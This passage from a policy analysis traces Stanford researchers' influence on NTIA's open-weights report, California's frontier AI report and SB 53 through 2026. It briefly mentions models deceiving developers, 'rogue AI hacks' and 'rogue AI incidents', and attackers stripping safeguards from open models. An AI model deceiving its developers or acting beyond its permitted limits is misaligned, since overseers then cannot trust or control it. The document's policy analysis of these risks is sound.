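The harms with the best evidence largely fell outside the order's scope. Stable Diffusion XL, a well-known open image generator, has about 3 billion parameters, far below the order's threshold of tens of billions. In December 2023, the researchers had objected on similar grounds to licensing models by training compute, because image generators need comparatively little of it.

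### How much credit the researchers can claim

Bommasani told Stanford HAI that NTIA had drawn on the work for its report, and that the work had also "shaped the U.S. approach to open models". The citations support the first claim, but the second is harder to establish because so many others gave the same advice. In one note, NTIA quotes 17 comments in support of a marginal risk test, including those from Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and civil society groups such as Public Knowledge.

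Some of those voices were not independent of the researchers. The paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which are all among the 17. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Kapoor and colleagues by name, and SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, cited Stanford work in its comment. The first comment that NTIA quotes, from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, matches a paragraph of the Stanford comment word for word. Bommasani lists both comments on his website, the working group's under Nelson's name.

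The researchers had probably done much to spread the idea that so many commenters then recommended. But some of them worked for companies with a commercial interest in open weights, and their paper asked for strong evidence before government restricted open weights. That does not make the framework wrong, and university authors far outnumbered company authors, but the overlap between authors and commenters makes the commenters' agreement less impressive than 17 separate endorsements would be.

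NTIA might well have reached the same recommendation without Stanford. Publishing weights was already legal, and the agency described its approach as a continuation of long-standing US support for wide access to digital technology. The researchers' influence is easier to see in NTIA's analysis than in its recommendation not to restrict open weights.

### The case for limits

Other commenters wanted government to act before harm occurred. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) for better forecasts of when highly capable AI would arrive, and for government to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA partly met the first request with its monitoring plan, but refused the second for the time being.

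OpenAI cited state-backed hackers whom it and Microsoft had caught using its models and cut off. It said that catching them and cutting them off would have been impossible if they had been running a copy on their own machines. Johns Hopkins pointed to Evo, an open biology model. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on data about a class of viruses that infect humans, so others may be able to add a dangerous ability that a developer left out of a model.

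Kapoor and colleagues had already answered part of this case by pointing out that the safeguards on closed models also fail, and that a company has to recognise misuse before it can stop it. NTIA added that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models, and that they would hinder safety research. These replies show that restriction has drawbacks and limits, but they do not address OpenAI's example, in which monitoring did work. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that closed models are easier to monitor.

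The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof when a release cannot be undone. The Stanford signatories wanted substantial evidence before government imposed substantive requirements. NTIA's warning that such evidence may come too late is a strong argument against applying that standard to the most capable models. In their post on the brief, the researchers had accepted that government should invest in early warning signs, but did not say which sign would be enough to stop a release.

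### The cyber finding in 2026

NTIA's own notes already contained reasons to doubt the low rating for vulnerability detection. Researchers had shown that closed models could find security flaws in websites without human help. The security company CrowdStrike had reported that criminals were using Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. That is a different kind of attack, but it shows that criminals were willing to use open models.

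The delay before open models gain the abilities of closed ones therefore matters a great deal. In 2024 commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which makes open models, gave examples of eight to ten months, and Meta thought that no general estimate was possible. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a figure for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

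This supports one of the assumptions behind the 2024 rating, since defenders using the best closed models still have better tools than attackers using open ones. But the advantage lasts only about half a year. After that, an attacker can download a model of similar ability, remove its safeguards and use it where no company is watching. Defenders have to find and fix the flaws within that time, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

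The delay does not measure marginal risk, because it does not show how many attacks open models have made possible or how many flaws defenders have fixed with them. It does show that the rating needs to be redone. Kapoor and colleagues rated the models of early 2024, and their rating depended on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so officials should not cite the rating as a description of today's models.

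### Later advice

The researchers kept advising Washington after NTIA's report. According to Stanford HAI, Bommasani, Liang, Ho and two colleagues responded in September 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. In March 2025 a group that again included all three responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan.

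The 2025 reply, published by Stanford HAI, argued that continued access to open models helps researchers reproduce results and examine models for risks, and sustains American leadership. It cited both the Kapoor paper and NTIA's report, which are not fully independent sources because NTIA had drawn on the paper.

In its July 2025 plan, the White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. Bommasani presents this as a continuation of the approach his work had shaped. The outcome is the same, but the White House's main reasons were that open models are valuable to start-ups and researchers, and that the United States would benefit if American models became the world's standard.

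In December 2025 Stanford HAI published *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on the capable open-weight models that Chinese companies were releasing and their spread around the world. Hashimoto co-wrote the brief, as he had the centre's 2023 proposal for the EU. An American restriction on releasing weights would not bind the Chinese developers, a problem that NTIA had raised in 2024.

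## The California report on frontier AI policy, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener, to regulate frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given time. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOPs and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the rules. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, its developer could have faced a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

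Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but said that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto left the developers of an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. Newsom then asked three academics to lead a working group to analyse where frontier models were heading, what risks they carried and which guardrails would work.

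### The working group

The co-leads were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of HAI; Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Bommasani and Carnegie's Scott Singer were the lead writers. Liang and Ho were among the five senior advisers, and ten of the 13 members of the writing and editing group came from Stanford. In total, 14 of the 23 named contributors were Stanford researchers. All the contributors wrote in a personal capacity.

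Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 article for *Fortune*, she argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, and that its shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models. Her start-up, World Labs, also had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Newsom had therefore given the next step to a group whose co-lead already agreed with him. But the outside reviewers of the group's draft included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047. The final report also discussed at length biological weapons and loss of control, the risks that most worried the bill's supporters.

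### "Trust but verify"

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Under this approach, government should draw on developers' expertise because they know more about their models than anyone else, but outsiders must be able to check developers' claims.

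The California Report on Frontier AI Policy used the histories of tobacco and oil to argue that independent assessment could have corrected the public record much sooner. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public the companies stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one mild line of warning on each packet. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative.

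The California report used the internet as its example of bad timing. Engineers designed the first internet protocols for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's program infected between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its security flaws were too deeply embedded to remove. Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts were shorter examples of regulation that made people safer without crippling an industry.

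Some readers of the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. The report states that the comparison was not meant to suggest the same motives. The choice of cases is a more serious problem. The danger was real in all six, and none involves a technology that governments regulated early for fear of a harm that never came. The cases show that delay can be harmful, but not how often early action is a mistake.

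### What the report recommended

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose more about five things: how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect model weights from theft and test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. Developers scored an average of only 15 per cent on the last of these in the 2024 edition of the centre's Transparency Index. Bommasani and colleagues favoured public disclosure because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. They expected the cost to be low, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

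Developers cannot disclose problems they have not noticed, so the California report also recommended third-party evaluation, in which people independent of the developer test a model. Thousands of outsiders are willing to do this, but companies' terms of service often forbid it, and a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report therefore proposed a safe harbour to protect researchers who test models in good faith from such retaliation. Computer security researchers already have something similar. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbour for AI research in an open letter in March 2024, and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, an HAI brief of February 2025 by Klyman, Bommasani, Liang and others, had also made the case for one. A safe harbour lets researchers test models they can already use, but does not give them access to models that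 a company keeps to itself.

"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" pointed out a gap in whistleblower law. Most protections cover employees who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of danger more broadly, and weigh the benefits of covering contractors against the drawbacks.

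The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also recommended adverse event reporting, which Stanford researchers had proposed to the EU in 2023. Developers would have to report harmful incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The report advised starting with a short list of harms and reviewing it regularly, since an overly broad definition would make the important reports hard to find. It also suggested that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This exemption would weaken the system, which is useful largely because it catches problems that the tests missed.

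The last question was which developers the rules should cover. The authors distinguished thresholds based on the company's size, the cost of building the model, its test results and its impact in use, and advised choosing whichever fits the purpose of the rule. They then added three practical tests:

- How early can a developer tell that the rule will apply?
- How easily can anyone measure the quantity?
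- Can outsiders verify it?

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy supported using training compute at most as a first filter, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. The report favored test results and impact in principle but acknowledged that neither was ready. It warned against general measures of company size because small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had.

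### From the draft to the final version

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the March 2025 draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. The final version had a sharper critique of compute thresholds and more on whistleblowers who are not employees. It also clarified that the safe harbour was for researchers, not AI companies.

The most important addition was new evidence of severe risks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

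"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" did not include the precise definitions of terms such as "adverse event" that some commenters had wanted. It also proposed no figure for any threshold, took no position on any bill, and did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental impact of data centres.

### The dispute over evidence

Newsom's demand for evidence carried a risk that the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described in February 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argued that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They noted that tobacco and oil companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that AI regulation should first aim to identify risks, and listed 15 measures that would help.

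The California Report on Frontier AI Policy gave two answers. It called for accepting a broader range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, and argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. It also recommended policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars, including Liang, Ho and the three co-leads, made a similar case in the journal *Science*. Their paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

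This position was more flexible than the one Bommasani, Liang, Ho and others took in March 2024, when they told NTIA that substantive requirements for developers should wait for substantial evidence. It meets much of the objection, since both sides now recommend similar first steps, but they could still disagree about what to do when the evidence is alarming but incomplete. According to the report, some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away and others thought they might be months away. SB 1047 would have dealt with such cases by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The report does not specify what finding would justify stopping a release.

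### What SB 53 took up

Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, in early 2025. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added disclosure duties that drew on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The table compares the report with the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

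| Subject | The report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Public disclosure of risks, safeguards, security and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model |
| Training data and later use | Public disclosure | No duty (a separate 2024 California law deals with training data) |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent checks and a safe harbour | Large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators; no compulsory audits and no safe harbour |
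| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Adverse events | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days; members of the public may report them |
| Thresholds | Not compute alone; avoid general measures of company size | More than 10^26 FLOPs; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |

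The law mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It leaves developers to set their own safety standards, but a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

That duty also partly closes the gap in whistleblower law. A large developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework now breaks state law, and ordinary California law protects any employee who reports that. The special protection for reporting dangers that break no rule is much narrower. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that limited who qualifies. The amendments removed contractors, including outside testers, so "illusion" is a fair description of their protection, though it is too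 strong for the law as a whole.

The law's thresholds follow the report less closely than its other provisions do. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, yet he signed a law with the same compute threshold and an added revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report's warning about company size in opposing the later bill, but did not mention that the report also accepts small-business exemptions meant to help start-ups.

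An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to satisfy opponents dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

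The amendments also added a standard close to marginal risk. Under SB 53, a danger does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

### Did the report lead to the law?

Bommasani has claimed that the report "led to" the first US laws on frontier AI. There is good evidence that it influenced SB 53. In the law's opening findings, the legislature praised the working group's principles and repeated several of them almost word for word. The report had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments. The law's version of that sentence omits third-party evaluations, which suggests that legislators worked from the report's text and edited it to fit their compromise.

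The law also borrows from the report, less prominently, in its section on future changes. Each year the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, it must apply the report's three practical tests, which are how soon developers can tell whether the law applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

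The politicians also credited the report. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described the bill as enacting the group's recommendations, and Newsom (2025) wrote in *SB 53 Signing Message* that the bill "builds on the work of this report". Both men had a political reason to do so. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, and Newsom could present his change of course as the result of expert advice.

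Much of SB 53 is older than the report. SB 1047 already included published safety protocols, whistleblower protections, incident reporting, the 10^26 threshold and a plan for a public computing cluster. When Wiener introduced SB 53, before the draft report came out, he said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. He would probably have tried again even without the report. The report mainly steered the bill towards disclosure and made it easier for Newsom to sign.

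The claim that the report influenced legislation is weaker for other states. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but the California report mentions that legislators in both states were already considering such bills. The report may have affected these laws indirectly, since the version New York's governor signed in December 2025 was closer to California's law than the original bill was.

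### The law in operation

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a few days after Anthropic published its framework. Outsiders can read such frameworks but not the incident reports that the Office of Emergency Services collects, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

The law's narrow definition of an incident soon became a problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Developers have to report only if someone has died or been injured, a catastrophe has occurred, or a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the law.

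Bommasani and colleagues had advised a narrow start, so this is partly due to the report. But they also wanted regular reviews and suggested giving agencies the power to add new kinds of incident. SB 53 gives no agency that power, and the Department of Technology's annual review covers only which models and developers count as "frontier".

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading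 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor returned to these measures only after incidents had occurred, which lends some support to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's worry about delay.

Federal law could still override California's. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. The tobacco case in The California Report on Frontier AI Policy gives a reason to be wary of pre-emption, because weak federal rules had blocked stronger state ones.

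The Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Rob Reich of HAI and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley, who had reviewed the 2025 draft, advised the department in September 2026. In November, Singer and Cuéllar published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement the law, with 11 co-authors, not including Bommasani.
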